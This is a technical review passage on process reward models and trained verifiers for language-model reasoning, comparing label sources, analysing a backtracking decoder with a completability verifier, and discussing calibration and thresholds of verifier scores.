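In a formal proof, the state of the proof assistant can play the same role. Suppose the goal is to prove that 6 is divisible by 4 or by 3. A proof may validly begin by choosing the first alternative, which leaves the false goal that 6 is divisible by 4. If the system doesn't allow the choice to be withdrawn, the proof can't be completed, even though the assistant accepted every step. A step-correctness label would be positive here and a completability label negative, the reverse of step 3 in the worked example.

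Agents that act on the world can reach dead ends through irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file. In such settings, completability may be easier to define than correctness. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of a single action by an agent is not clear-cut, unlike that of a step in mathematics, so researchers have to estimate it from eventual outcomes.

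### Human, judge and rollout labels compared

Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources and gave them two tests. In the first, best-of-8, a generator wrote eight solutions to each problem, the PRM picked one, and only that solution's final answer counted. The results are averages over seven collections of problems. In the second, the ProcessBench benchmark, a model must find the first wrong step of a solution or conclude that there is none. The F1 score on ProcessBench is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on correct ones.

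| Source of labels | Training examples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, new data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge, same new data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The PRM trained on human labels scored clearly highest on ProcessBench, with the least training data. On best-of-8, the order of the last three rows is reversed, but the differences are only about half a point each. None of these PRMs beat a majority vote among the eight answers, which scored 66.2%.

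The reversal makes sense if each PRM learned what its labels record. Rollouts measure progress toward a right answer, which is what Best-of-8 requires a PRM to predict, while the human labellers looked for wrong steps, as ProcessBench requires. The two tasks differ most on solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. On such solutions in ProcessBench, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data found the error 3.8% of the time, compared with 38.2% for the one trained on PRM800K.

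The formula for hard labels suggests that rollouts also give many correct steps a negative label on hard problems, where v is low even after correct steps. The behaviour of the PRM trained on the new rollout data was consistent with this. It recognised 91% of the correct grade-school solutions as correct but only 41% of the correct olympiad solutions, compared with 95% and 87% for the PRM trained on human labels. However, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data recognised 94% of the correct olympiad solutions, and its low score came from missing almost all the errors. Rollout labels can evidently be too negative or too positive, depending on the completer and the problems.

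Zhang and colleagues also varied how many of the eight rollouts had to succeed before a step counted as correct. Performance on both tests fell as the threshold rose from one success to seven, so they recommend the ordinary hard label, which requires only one. A higher threshold moves the label from the second property towards the third and marks more correct steps on hard problems as wrong, so a lower threshold is better for a PRM that is supposed to recognise correct steps.

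Zhang and colleagues' comparison of hard and soft labels was less direct. With 3 million examples, the two did about equally well. They then kept only the 1.5 million examples where the rollouts and a language model judge placed the first error at the same step, and hard labels did much better on both tests. They argue that a step is either correct or not, so a soft label of 0.4 on a correct step only confuses a model that should learn the difference. This reasoning applies if the goal is to judge whether a step is correct, but 0.4 may be exactly the right label if the goal is to predict success.

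The final 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on hard labels after the same filtering, scored 67.6% on best-of-8 and 73.5 on ProcessBench, beating every other PRM in the table on both tests. A label that combines two sources can therefore serve both purposes, although the larger dataset surely contributed to the scores.

What the labels measure also determines how to turn step scores into a score for the whole solution. If each score is the probability that one step is correct, given that the earlier ones are, multiplying them gives the probability that all are correct. But multiplying success probabilities makes no sense, because the last one already takes the whole solution into account. In the worked example, the last score is 1 because the finished solution has the right answer, yet the product would be 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 1, or about 0.1. In line with this, Zhang and colleagues found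 that the last score worked best for PRMs trained on rollouts, and the product or the minimum worked best for those trained on labels from people or a judge.

### Labels for reasoning that corrects itself

PRM800K stops at the first error, and Zhang and colleagues likewise dropped every step after the first negative label. A PRM trained on such data has seen few prefixes like the one that ends with step 4. Yang and colleagues tested what follows from this with two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. In one set every step was correct, and in the other the model had made mistakes and corrected them. They measured how often three existing PRMs judged the solutions to be correct:

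| PRM | Every step correct | Mistakes corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

Yang and colleagues interpret the drop as a loss of accuracy. That is right for the third property, since these solutions all succeeded. But a PRM that estimates whether every step is correct ought to reject the second set, and by that standard Qwen's 88% is the worst result in the column. Math-Shepherd's 27% is the most surprising figure, because rollout labeling should usually accept mistakes that a model can correct. One possible reason is that the completer used to produce those labels rarely corrected itself.

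To fix this, they label each step by how it handles earlier errors. A step that builds on a mistake is incorrect (error propagation), while a step that corrects the mistake or starts a new, sound approach is correct (error cessation). In the example, step 3 would be negative and step 4 positive. Labels can return from negative to positive because each describes only the latest step, not the whole prefix. A reasoning model assigned the labels. When people checked labels from three candidate judges, they found 96% of those from OpenAI's o1 acceptable, but only 67% of those from GPT-4o.

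Yang and colleagues labelled the same solutions, with nearly a million steps, using both rollouts and a judge. The rollouts alone took about 23,000 hours on A100 graphics processors. The PRM trained on rollout labels was right 76.0% of the time when choosing among 64 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, and the one trained on judge labels was right 78.6% of the time. When a different model wrote the solutions, the figures were 43.6% and 51.8%. This larger gap fits the finding that rollout labels depend on the completer.

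This is good evidence for judge labels over hard rollout labels on long reasoning, but much weaker evidence that labels after the first error matter. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues cut off every solution at its first error, and accuracy on MATH with 64 candidates fell from 79.2% to 78.0%. Adding more solutions to replace the lost labels brought it back to 79.2%. On AIME, the full labels still did better, 23.3% against 16.7%, but that is a difference of two problems out of 30.

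### Measuring how much a prefix helps

*From Correctness to Utility* (Zhou, Cao and Ye, 2026) makes the most direct attempt to label usefulness, with its Prefix Utility Model. It defines the gain of a prefix as a model's success rate with the prefix minus its success rate from scratch. In the worked example, the prefix through step 4 has a gain of 0.9 minus the starting value. Six small language models each wrote eight continuations of every prefix. Zhou and colleagues rescaled each model's gains, averaged them across the six models, and trained the Prefix Utility Model on 280,000 pairs of prefixes to give the higher score to the prefix with the larger average gain.

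Both prefixes of a pair belong to the same problem, and this matters for what the labels measure. Write q(p) for a student's success rate after prefix p and q₀ for its rate from scratch. The difference between two gains is

(q(p₁) − q₀) − (q(p₂) − q₀) = q(p₁) − q(p₂).

The starting success rate cancels because each training pair compares prefixes of the same problem. In a comparison across problems, it would distinguish a helpful prefix from an easy question. The model learns from a ranking of prefixes by success probability, averaged over six generators. This is the third property, with less dependence on any single completer. The fourth property appears only when Zhou and colleagues subtract the scores of successive prefixes to reward a model for progress.

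They compared the model with three other kinds of PRM in beam search: an ordinary PRM that classifies steps, Li and Li's ranking model, and a conditional reward model, which links partial solutions to their final outcomes. All four used the same underlying language model. The table gives accuracy on 500 MATH problems when the search considers 4 or 100 candidates at each stage.

| Scoring model | Qwen2.5-3B, 4 candidates | Qwen2.5-3B, 100 candidates | Llama-3.1-8B, 4 candidates | Llama-3.1-8B, 100 candidates |
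|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 66.4% | 69.2% | 43.2% | 23.0% |
| Ranking model | 65.6% | 66.0% | 42.8% | 53.0% |
| Conditional reward model | 67.6% | 74.6% | 50.2% | 65.6% |
| Prefix Utility Model | 71.8% | 78.0% | 57.4% | 73.6% |

The Prefix Utility Model did best in every column. With the ordinary PRM, a wider search nearly halved the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, presumably because a search over more candidates was more likely to find prefixes that the PRM overrated.

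The ordinary PRM in this comparison also learned from rollout labels, taken from Math-Shepherd, rather than from human judgements of correctness, so the results give less support for utility over correctness than Zhou and colleagues suggest. It also scored each prefix by its lowest step score, which worked badly for rollout-trained PRMs in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. The comparison with the ranking model is cleaner because both models learned from the same pool of prefixes. Even there, subtracting the starting rate can't explain the advantage, because that rate cancels out. The advantage more likely comes from averaging over six students and from how the pairs were chosen, with near-ties marked as ties and contradictory cases left out.

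The choice of students has a measurable effect. A hint that helps a weak student may not help one that would have found it anyway. Students of similar ability agreed more closely about which prefixes helped. When Zhou and colleagues gave weaker students more weight, the resulting model was better at selecting among a weak generator's solutions, and giving stronger students more weight made it better at selecting among a strong generator's solutions.

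Good rollout labels also don't have to take more computation than crude ones. The Prefix Utility Model's labels took 6.72 million continuations by student models averaging 2 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues estimate that Math-Shepherd's labels took about 35.6 million continuations by a model with 7 billion parameters, and 18.5 times as much computation.

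## What happened when a completability verifier was trained?

Labels can also record completability itself, if a program can find the token at which an output became impossible to complete. Botta and colleagues trained verifiers on such labels for two tasks, completing strings of nested brackets and writing test cases for a short Python function. Each verifier is a single linear layer that takes the generator's internal representation of the prefix as input.

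### The backtracking algorithm

Where tokenwise rejection sampling redraws only the rejected token, Botta and colleagues let the sampler erase several tokens at once, a limited number of times. Their algorithm has two settings: the quota Q is the number of backtracks it may make, and the stride B is the number of tokens it erases each time. It starts with an empty output and repeats these steps:

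1. Draw one token from the generator and append it to the output.
2. If any quota is left, run the verifier on the prompt and the output so far. If the verifier accepts, return to step 1.
3. If the verifier rejects, erase the last B tokens, including the one just drawn, and reduce the quota by one.
4. Write B new tokens, each time taking the generator's most probable token, and return to step 1.

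The loop stops at an end-of-sequence token or at the length limit.

Suppose the output must be a valid string of six brackets, with Q = 1 and B = 2. The generator has written `{()(` and then draws `}`, which creates a dead end, and the verifier rejects the result. The algorithm erases two brackets, leaving `{()`. If the most probable next brackets are `}` and then `(`, the string becomes `{()}(` and needs only a final `)`. With B = 1, the algorithm would have erased only the `}`. If `}` was also the most probable next bracket, the algorithm would have written it again.

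The stride means erasing more than just the token that caused the dead end. Erasing that token alone is enough in principle, because some other token keeps the prefix completable, but the generator may give that other token a very low probability. Erasing more of the text lets the generator take a different route, where it is likely to write the right token.

Botta and colleagues regenerate the erased tokens greedily because they found that unusual prefixes cause some of the generator's mistakes. Choosing the most probable tokens brings the text closer to the generator's training data. But greedy choices are deterministic, so if the erased tokens were already the most probable ones, the generator produces them again and backtracking changes nothing.

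The quota limits the extra work to Q × B generator calls and guarantees that the algorithm stops even if the verifier rejects everything. Once the quota is spent, however, the algorithm ignores the verifier and samples as usual. It can therefore return an invalid output even if every verdict was right, which tokenwise rejection sampling with the completability oracle never does. (Rohatgi and colleagues later replaced the fixed quota and stride with a random walk that has formal guarantees.)

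### Training on brackets

For the first task, Botta and colleagues trained a small transformer on Dyck strings of length 32 with round and square brackets. Round brackets were four times as common as square ones. The model made no mistakes on new strings of the same kind, so the researchers gave it harder prompts of 25 to 31 brackets, in which square brackets were four times as common as round ones. With top-p sampling at 0.9, the model completed 94.23% of these correctly.

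They then collected 441 prompts on which the model had failed. A rule-based parser found the first wrong bracket in each completion and cut the string right after it. They drew another 441 correct strings, with the same distribution of lengths, from the same unusual distribution as the prompts. The verifier, which had only 1,024 trainable weights, had to tell the two groups apart using the 512 numbers that the generator's last layer computes at the final bracket. After training on 792 strings, it correctly classified 93% of the other 90, averaged over ten repetitions.

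In their slides, Botta and colleagues describe the label as 1 if the prefix is grammatical and 0 otherwise. Here a label of 1 also means that the prefix is completable, because the procedure that produced the correct strings always leaves room to close every bracket. Without that room, a grammatical prefix could have too many open brackets to complete, like `{({(` in the earlier six-bracket example.

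### Prefixes that led to mistakes

Removing the wrong bracket from the end of an error string leaves an error-inducing prefix, a completable string that the generator continued incorrectly. From these prefixes, top-p sampling produced a valid string 33.1% of the time and greedy decoding 33.4%.

Botta and colleagues first forced one backtrack at each such prefix, without using a verifier, and then continued with top-p sampling. Erasing one bracket raised accuracy to 36.6%, two to 43.8%, four to 59.1% and eight to 79.0%. Next, they let the trained verifier decide when to backtrack:

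| Quota Q | Stride B = 2 | Stride B = 4 | Stride B = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.1% | 50.0% | 60.4% |
| 2 | 45.7% | 63.4% | 76.2% |
| 4 | 51.8% | 76.2% | 92.1% |

The rise in accuracy from 33.1% to 92.1% probably overstates how well the method completes a given prefix. The original prompts had at least 25 of the 32 brackets, so the generator had written at most six by the time it made its mistake. The forced backtrack of eight must have erased part of the prompt too. The published algorithm keeps the prompt separate from the output, so the sampler can't erase it. But greedy decoding succeeds from only a third of these prefixes, so regenerating greedily from an unchanged prefix could hardly reach 92%. The program presumably erased the end of the prefix and wrote an easier one. Accuracy counts any valid string of length 32, so this counts as a success, but it wouldn't help a user who needed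 the original prefix completed.

The verifier also rejected many prefixes that could be completed. With Q = 4 and B = 6, it triggered 489 backtracks. When Botta and colleagues had the generator continue from the rejected prefixes without backtracking, it produced a valid string 51% of the time with top-p sampling. They conclude that the backtracks were necessary, because 51% is far below 92%. But a dead end can't lead to a valid string, so if the recorded prefixes include the bracket that triggered each rejection, as the published algorithm implies, about half of the rejections were wrong by the definition of completability. Even with Q = 1, the figure was at least 31%.

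These rejections may still have been useful, since a prefix from which the generator fails half the time is worth abandoning. The verifier seems to have learned to recognise both dead ends and prefixes that are difficult for the generator. This is plausible for a classifier that reads the generator's representations. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) showed that a linear classifier could predict whether a model's code would be correct from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before any code was written. An empty output is completable whenever the task has a solution, so completability can't explain that prediction, and the classifier must be using something related to the model's chance of success.

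### New prompts

Error-inducing prefixes are a selected set, so Botta and colleagues also tested 10,000 new prompts from the unusual distribution, with Q = 4 and B = 4. The table gives the average number of invalid strings over five runs.

| Sampling method | No verifier | Verifier and backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| Top-p at 0.9 | 240.0 | 179.4 |
| Full distribution | 461.8 | 200.0 |
| Top-p at 0.9, without greedy regeneration | (same as first row) | 245.8 |

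Backtracking reduced errors by 57% when the generator sampled from its full distribution, but by only 25% with top-p sampling. The improvement was therefore smaller with top-p sampling on this task, although Botta and colleagues write that it does not diminish. Backtracking and top-p sampling both prevent mistakes that come from drawing an improbable token, so their benefits partly overlap.

The last row matters more because it shows that, without greedy regeneration, the verifier and backtracking made no improvement over top-p sampling alone (245.8 errors against 240.0). The gain on new prompts therefore depended on how the algorithm rewrote the erased brackets. No run in the comparison was greedy throughout, so we can't tell how much of the gain greedy decoding would have achieved without a verifier.

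An accuracy of 94.23% on the first set of prompts corresponds to 577 errors per 10,000, more than twice the 240 on the second. This difference is unexplained, as both sets came from the same distribution and used the same top-p setting. The comparison within the second set is still fair, since all the methods were tested on the same prompts.

Botta and colleagues examined 225 errors that remained after backtracking. In 222, the generator had used the wrong type of closing bracket, and in the other three it had ended the string too early. The algorithm had used its whole quota in every case, so they suggest that a larger quota might help. But in all 23 of the errors they print in detail, the wrong token was the generator's most probable one, with a probability between 0.52 and 0.998. Greedy regeneration would repeat such a mistake unless it also changed an earlier bracket, so a larger quota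 might fix fewer errors than they hope.

Backtracking did not noticeably reduce the variety of completions. Across 100 prompts with ten completions each, the average number of different completions per prompt was 5.52 with backtracking on the full distribution, 5.84 without it, and 5.47 with top-p sampling at 0.9.

### Test cases for a Python function

The second task uses the 7-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama, a language model for code that Meta released in 2023. Each prompt shows a function that adds two numbers, with eight test cases for it, and then a function with a meaningless name, such as `knk`, that appends an item to a list. The model has to write eight test cases for the second function. A correct test case is `assert knk([1], 2) == [1, 2]`.

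CodeLlama makes mistakes even on this task. In one example from the paper, it wrote that appending 1 to the list `[2]` gives `[1, 2]` instead of `[2, 1]`. Once the generator writes 1 as the first item of the answer, no continuation can make the test correct, and a parser that accounts for what the function does can find that point. Botta and colleagues trained the verifier in almost the same way as before, but on representations from layer 27 of CodeLlama instead of the last layer, layer 31.

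Each run made ten attempts for each of ten function names that the verifier had not seen in training, with 800 test cases requested in total. The score is the number of different correct test cases divided by 800. Greedy decoding scored only 0.013, or about ten different correct tests, because it kept writing the same ones.

Botta and colleagues tested 42 combinations of top-p threshold and temperature to find the best baseline without a verifier. A higher temperature makes improbable tokens more likely. The best combination was a threshold of 0.95 and a temperature of 1.0, and all the methods in the next table use it. In block best-of-n, the generator writes n candidates for each line and a verifier trained on whole lines selects one.

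| Method | Score, average of five runs |
|---|---|
| Backtracking, rule-based exact verifier | 0.719 ± 0.022 |
| Backtracking, trained verifier | 0.714 ± 0.011 |
| Block best-of-2 | 0.684 ± 0.038 |
| Backtracking, random verifier | 0.663 ± 0.027 |
| No verifier | 0.660 ± 0.042 |
| Block best-of-4 | 0.623 ± 0.036 |
| Block best-of-8 | 0.559 ± 0.038 |

The three backtracking methods use Q = 4 and B = 4. With the trained verifier, the generator produced about 43 more different correct tests than the 528 it produced without a verifier, and it needed 3% more generator calls (39,443 instead of 38,231). Block best-of-2 took about as many calls as backtracking, while best-of-8 took 122,933 and scored far worse. Always choosing the highest-scoring line probably makes the outputs more alike, and this score penalises repeats.

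The random verifier ignores the text and returns a random number. It scored 0.663, almost the same as generation with no verifier, so backtracking at arbitrary points doesn't help here, even with greedy regeneration. This is better evidence for the trained verifier than the bracket experiment. Greedy regeneration also mattered much less on this task. Without it, backtracking with the trained verifier still scored 0.711.

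How convincing the main comparison is depends on whether the ± figures are standard errors, as Botta and colleagues label them, or standard deviations. If they are standard errors, the verifier's lead of 0.054 over plain sampling is only 1.2 times its own standard error, and its lead over block best-of-2 is 0.8 times, so both could easily be chance. But the label is wrong in at least one place. The paper reports an average of 5.52 different bracket completions out of ten, with a standard error of 3.28 across 100 prompts. The average of 100 numbers between 0 and 10 can't have a standard error much above 0.5, so the 3.28 must be a standard deviation. If the test-case scores are mislabelled in the same way, the two leads are 2.8 and 1.7 standard errors. The advantage over plain sampling would then be fairly secure, and the advantage over block best-of-2 would remain uncertain.

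Backtracking helped more when the generator scored lower without it. At a temperature of 1.2 with no top-p cut-off, backtracking raised the score from 0.269 to 0.440. Botta and colleagues also gave the append function misleading names, such as `add` or `exp`. This lowered the score from 0.660 to 0.606 without a verifier, but only from 0.714 to 0.710 with backtracking.

### Choosing when to reject

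The trained verifier outputs a number between 0 and 1, which Botta and colleagues interpret as the probability that the prefix is completable. The algorithm needs a yes-or-no verdict, so it rejects prefixes that score below a threshold. About half of the training examples were wrong prefixes, which makes 0.5 the natural choice, but 0.1 usually worked better:

| Setting | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.5 |
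|---|---|---|
| Top-p 0.95, temperature 1.0 | 0.714 | 0.676 |
| Full distribution, temperature 1.0 | 0.639 | 0.604 |
| Full distribution, temperature 1.2 | 0.440 | 0.334 |
| Full distribution, temperature 1.0, stride 10 | 0.622 | 0.604 |
| As in the first row, but reading the last layer | 0.677 | 0.688 |

Botta and colleagues argue that a small quota of backtracks should be used for the clearest mistakes. A simple calculation supports this. An output can have 384 tokens, and the algorithm checks almost every token while it has backtracks left. A verifier that wrongly rejected 4% of correct prefixes would use up four backtracks after about 100 tokens, even if the generator had made no mistakes. Lowering the threshold reduces these false alarms but lets more real errors through.

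They state that a threshold of 0.1 was better in every setting they tried, but the last row, from their full table of results, is an exception. The differences in that row and in the second and fourth rows are well within the noise. Temperature 1.2 is the only setting where the lower threshold is clearly better however the ± figures are interpreted.

### Layers, depth and more backtracking

The choice of layer seems to matter less than Botta and colleagues suggest. They propose that layer 27 did better than the last layer (0.714 against 0.688) because the last layer is too specialised in predicting the next token. But scores across the 14 layers follow no steady pattern. Layer 3, near the input, scored 0.700, while layers 25 and 29, close to layer 27, scored 0.672 and 0.676. Layer 11 scored 0.650, slightly below the baseline without a verifier. Differences of this size between neighbouring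 layers look like noise, and picking the best of 14 noisy scores tends to overstate how good that layer is.

Deeper verifiers did not improve the task score. Networks with two, four and eight layers classified 97% of validation prefixes correctly, compared with 96% for the single layer, but they scored lower on the task, at 0.687, 0.699 and 0.684. These differences are too small to show that depth is harmful, but they suggest that raising validation accuracy from 96% to 97% does little to improve the task score.

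When Botta and colleagues replaced the trained verifier with an exact one, a program that applies the rules of the task, the score rose by only 0.005. They conjecture that the generator now limits the score, and that unnecessary backtracks give it more chances to make mistakes.

The evidence that more backtracking hurts is weak, however. Raising the quota from 4 to 10 lowered the trained verifier's score from 0.714 to 0.692, which is within the noise, and left the exact verifier's almost unchanged at 0.717. Botta and colleagues compare a score of 0.622 for a stride of 10 with 0.714 for a stride of 4, but their full results list the 0.622 under sampling from the full distribution, where a stride of 4 scored 0.639. With the same sampling method, the longer stride made little difference. More backtracking clearly didn't help on this task, but it helped a lot on the error-inducing bracket prefixes.

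The generator is a bottleneck only for this algorithm. With exact verdicts and no quota, tokenwise rejection sampling would make every finished test correct. The exact verifier's score of 0.719 reflects the small quota and greedy regeneration as well as the quality of CodeLlama. It also reflects the scoring, because a verifier that checks only correctness can't stop the generator from repeating a correct test, or from writing seven tests when the prompt asks for eight, as it did in one of the printed examples.

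### Labels from a program that knows the answer

In both tasks, the labels came from a program that could already do what the verifier was trained to do. For Dyck strings, a decoder that blocked wrong brackets by the exact counting rule would have made no errors on the 10,000 new prompts, compared with 179.4 for the trained verifier. For the test cases, the parser only has to append an item to a list. The experiments are therefore evidence that a few hundred examples are enough for a small classifier to learn whether a partial output can be completed, for one artificial grammar and one very simple function. They don't give a reason to train a classifier where an exact check exists.

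*Verifiers in the Loop* (2026) applies exact tools directly to a harder task, translating programs from one language to another. It runs compilers, type checkers and tests while the model is still writing, but only at natural boundaries, such as the end of a statement or function, where their results are meaningful. When a check fails, the decoder can return to the part of the program where the error arose instead of backing up a fixed number of tokens.

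Trained verifiers are more useful where no such tool exists, but their labels must then come from another source. *ReProbe* (2025) trains small classifiers on a model's internal states to judge reasoning steps. In one test, the classifier took the internal states of Microsoft's Phi-4 as input and was trained on data labelled by another language model, Qwen3-8B. It chose better among complete solutions to MATH problems than two strong PRMs from the Qwen2.5-Math family, and it matched the strongest PRMs on grade-school problems. This suggests that small verifiers can work well on tasks beyond brackets and list functions. But the labels recorded whether each step was correct, so the result is not evidence that such a classifier can learn completability in free-form reasoning.

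## What does a trained verifier's score between 0 and 1 mean?

Botta and colleagues interpret their trained verifier's output as the probability that a prefix is completable. Many process reward models (PRMs) also output a number between 0 and 1, but it estimates the chance that a generator will succeed. For some prefixes, one of these probabilities is close to 1 and the other is close to 0.

### Confidence in a fact and the chance of an event

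A prefix either can or cannot be completed, so a completability score of 0.7 reflects the verifier's incomplete information. With enough computing time, an exact checker could replace that score with 0 or 1. The success probability v is the chance that the generator will complete the prefix correctly. If the generator does so in half of its runs, the right value is 0.5, and further analysis of the prefix will not change it.

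Suppose the task is to write two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is a given 600-digit number. A quick test can prove that the number is not prime without finding its factors. If it does, a correct answer exists, so confidence that the empty output can be completed should be 1. But if the factors are two large primes, a language model writing digits without a factoring program will almost never produce them, so v is practically 0.

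Averaged over everything the verifier is unsure about, v cannot exceed the probability that the prefix is completable, because v is 0 if the prefix is a dead end and at most 1 otherwise. A verifier that assigned a prefix a 60% chance of success but a 40% chance of being completable would be inconsistent.

The difference matters when someone tries a prefix more than once. Suppose two prefixes both score 0.5. Each run from the first independently succeeds half of the time. The second is either a dead end or certain to succeed, and the score doesn't show which. A single run has the same chance of success from either prefix, but the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds is 97% from the first and only 50% from the second.

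### What the labels and the loss produce

Most verifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy. For a score r and a label y between 0 and 1, the loss is −y log r − (1 − y) log(1 − r). If the labels of prefixes that look alike to the verifier average q, the expected loss is lowest at r = q, and squared error has the same minimum. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the score therefore approaches the average label:

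| Label | What the score approaches |
|---|---|
| An exact checker's verdict on the prefix | Probability that the prefix is completable |
| Result of one rollout, or the share of N rollouts that succeed | Success probability v |
| 1 if any of N rollouts succeeds | 1 − (1 − v)^N |
| A person's judgement of the steps | Probability that a labeller would approve |

The third row is common in practice. *GenPRM* (2025) describes the standard PRM as a classifier trained by cross-entropy on such hard labels, with the probability of the token "Yes" as its score. This score overstates the chance of success even if the model has learned the labels perfectly. With eight rollouts, the score is 0.94 where v is 0.3.

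### One generator, one decoding setting, one length limit

A success probability v depends on how the continuations are sampled. Suppose a generator has one decisive choice left and gives the right token a probability of 0.4 and a wrong one 0.6. If it samples from the full distribution, v is 0.4. At temperature 0.5, which squares the probabilities before rescaling them, v falls to 0.31. Greedy decoding and top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.5 always take the wrong token, so v is 0. Under every setting, v is also 0 if the rest of the solution needs 300 tokens and only 200 remain.

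Of these changes, only the length limit affects completability, and only if the constraint set includes it. Different generators can therefore share a completability score, whereas a success probability is specific to the generator and temperature for which it was estimated.

### From a score to a verdict

*FreePRM* (2025) flags the first step in a solution to score below a threshold as an error. As the threshold rises, the model accepts fewer correct solutions. Its accuracy on flawed solutions first improves and then drops sharply, probably because the test is to find the first wrong step, and a high threshold flags a sound step before it.

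What a given score implies also depends on how common dead ends are. Suppose a classifier was trained on equal numbers of completable prefixes and dead ends, and its scores g are accurate on such a mixture. Let π be the share of dead ends among the prefixes it meets in use. If only the proportions differ from training, Bayes' rule gives

P(dead end | g) = π(1 − g) / (π(1 − g) + (1 − π)g).

For an illustration, compare three values of π:

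| Score g | Half are dead ends | 10% are dead ends | 1% are dead ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 50% | 8% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 92% | 50% |

A score of 0.5 provides no evidence either way, so the probability of a dead end stays at the base rate. If 1% of prefixes are dead ends, a score of 0.1 raises that probability to only about 8%, and a score of 0.01 raises it to 50%.

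The best threshold also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a missed dead end wastes 200 tokens and a needless backtrack wastes 4. Rejecting is worthwhile whenever the probability of a dead end exceeds 4/204, or about 2%. If 1% of partial outputs are dead ends, this corresponds to a threshold of about 0.34 on the classifier's scale. If backtracks are scarce, and a needless one does as much harm as wasting 100 tokens, the threshold falls to about 0.02.

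A threshold of 0.1 usually worked better than 0.5 for Botta and colleagues. Class balance may be a second reason for this, besides the small number of backtracks. Their training set was balanced between good and bad prefixes, but most prefixes during generation are presumably good, so a score just under 0.5 was weak evidence of a mistake.

### Measuring calibration

A verifier is calibrated if the predicted event occurs for 70% of the prefixes it scores at 0.7, and likewise for every other score. One standard measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome. Another is the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions into bins by score, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. ECE is the average across bins of the absolute difference between a bin's average score and its average outcome, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

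Neither measure is enough alone. Suppose v is 0.9 for half of the prefixes and 0.1 for the rest, and compare three verifiers against these true values:

| Scores for the good and bad prefixes | Brier score | ECE | Ranks them correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.16 | 0 | No |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.1 | Yes |
| 1.0 and 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.4 | Yes |

The first verifier has a perfect ECE but is useless for choosing between prefixes. The third has the worst values on both measures but is as useful for this as the second.

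In studies of PRMs, the "outcome" is usually the share of successful rollouts, which is a noisy estimate of the true success probability v. With eight rollouts, even a verifier that always output v exactly would have an expected Brier score of v(1 − v)/8 on each prefix, which can be as high as 0.031.

### Scores that run too high

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, measured how far PRM scores exceed actual success rates. They used six generators with 1 to 8 billion parameters: two Llama models, two Qwen models, and two models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. Each generator wrote eight solutions per problem, then eight continuations from every intermediate prefix, at a temperature of 0.7. They estimated v for each prefix as the share of its continuations that were correct. The problems came from MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems,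 and the harder AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025.

The researchers tested three PRMs, mainly Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The table gives its ECE before and after their correction.

| Generator | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.401 | 0.087 |
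| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.476 | 0.076 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

Almost all of the error was overestimation. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, predictions above the measured success rate accounted for 0.402 of the Brier score of 0.414. Park and colleagues write that the problem is worse for weaker generators and harder problems. The MATH500 column supports the claim about weaker generators, but on AIME the two R1 models have the largest errors, even though one of them is the most accurate generator. This may be because their failed solutions look more competent.

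They attribute the overestimation to a PRM having no information about which generator will continue the prefix. The labels are probably a second cause. Zhang and colleagues trained this PRM on filtered hard labels, and under those labels a high score may be correct for a sound prefix even if the generator usually fails to finish it.

The correction lightly fine-tunes the PRM on rollouts from 500 other MATH problems, separately for each generator. The new model predicts the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of v instead of a single score. The loss for the 10% quantile penalises an overestimate nine times as heavily as an equal underestimate, which pushes the prediction down until the measured success rate falls below it only a tenth of the time. The table uses the 50% quantile. The table's best entry, 0.004, is little evidence that the correction works, because Llama-3.2-1B solves 0.4% of AIME problems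 and a model that always predicted failure would do about as well.

Simpler corrections apply the same adjustment to every score. Temperature scaling, for example, makes all predictions more or less extreme by the same factor. Park and colleagues found that such methods often helped with weak generators, whose scores were consistently too high, but typically failed on AIME.

Corrected scores make it possible to choose the number of attempts for each problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the formula for hard labels implies that a chance C of at least one success in n attempts requires

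n ≥ log(1 − C) / log(1 − p).

For C = 0.99, this is 7 attempts when p = 0.5 and 44 when p = 0.1. A PRM that scored the harder problem at 0.99 would allow a single attempt, which fails 90% of the time. To guard against this, Park and colleagues used the 10% quantile as p, with a maximum of 64 attempts. The original PRM then chose among the solutions. Results on MATH500 for three of the generators were:

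| Generator | One attempt | 64 attempts | Adaptive, original scores | Adaptive, corrected scores | Attempts used, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% | 46.2% | 64% of 64 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% | 83.7% | 23% of 64 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 75.7% | 85.7% | 31% of 64 |

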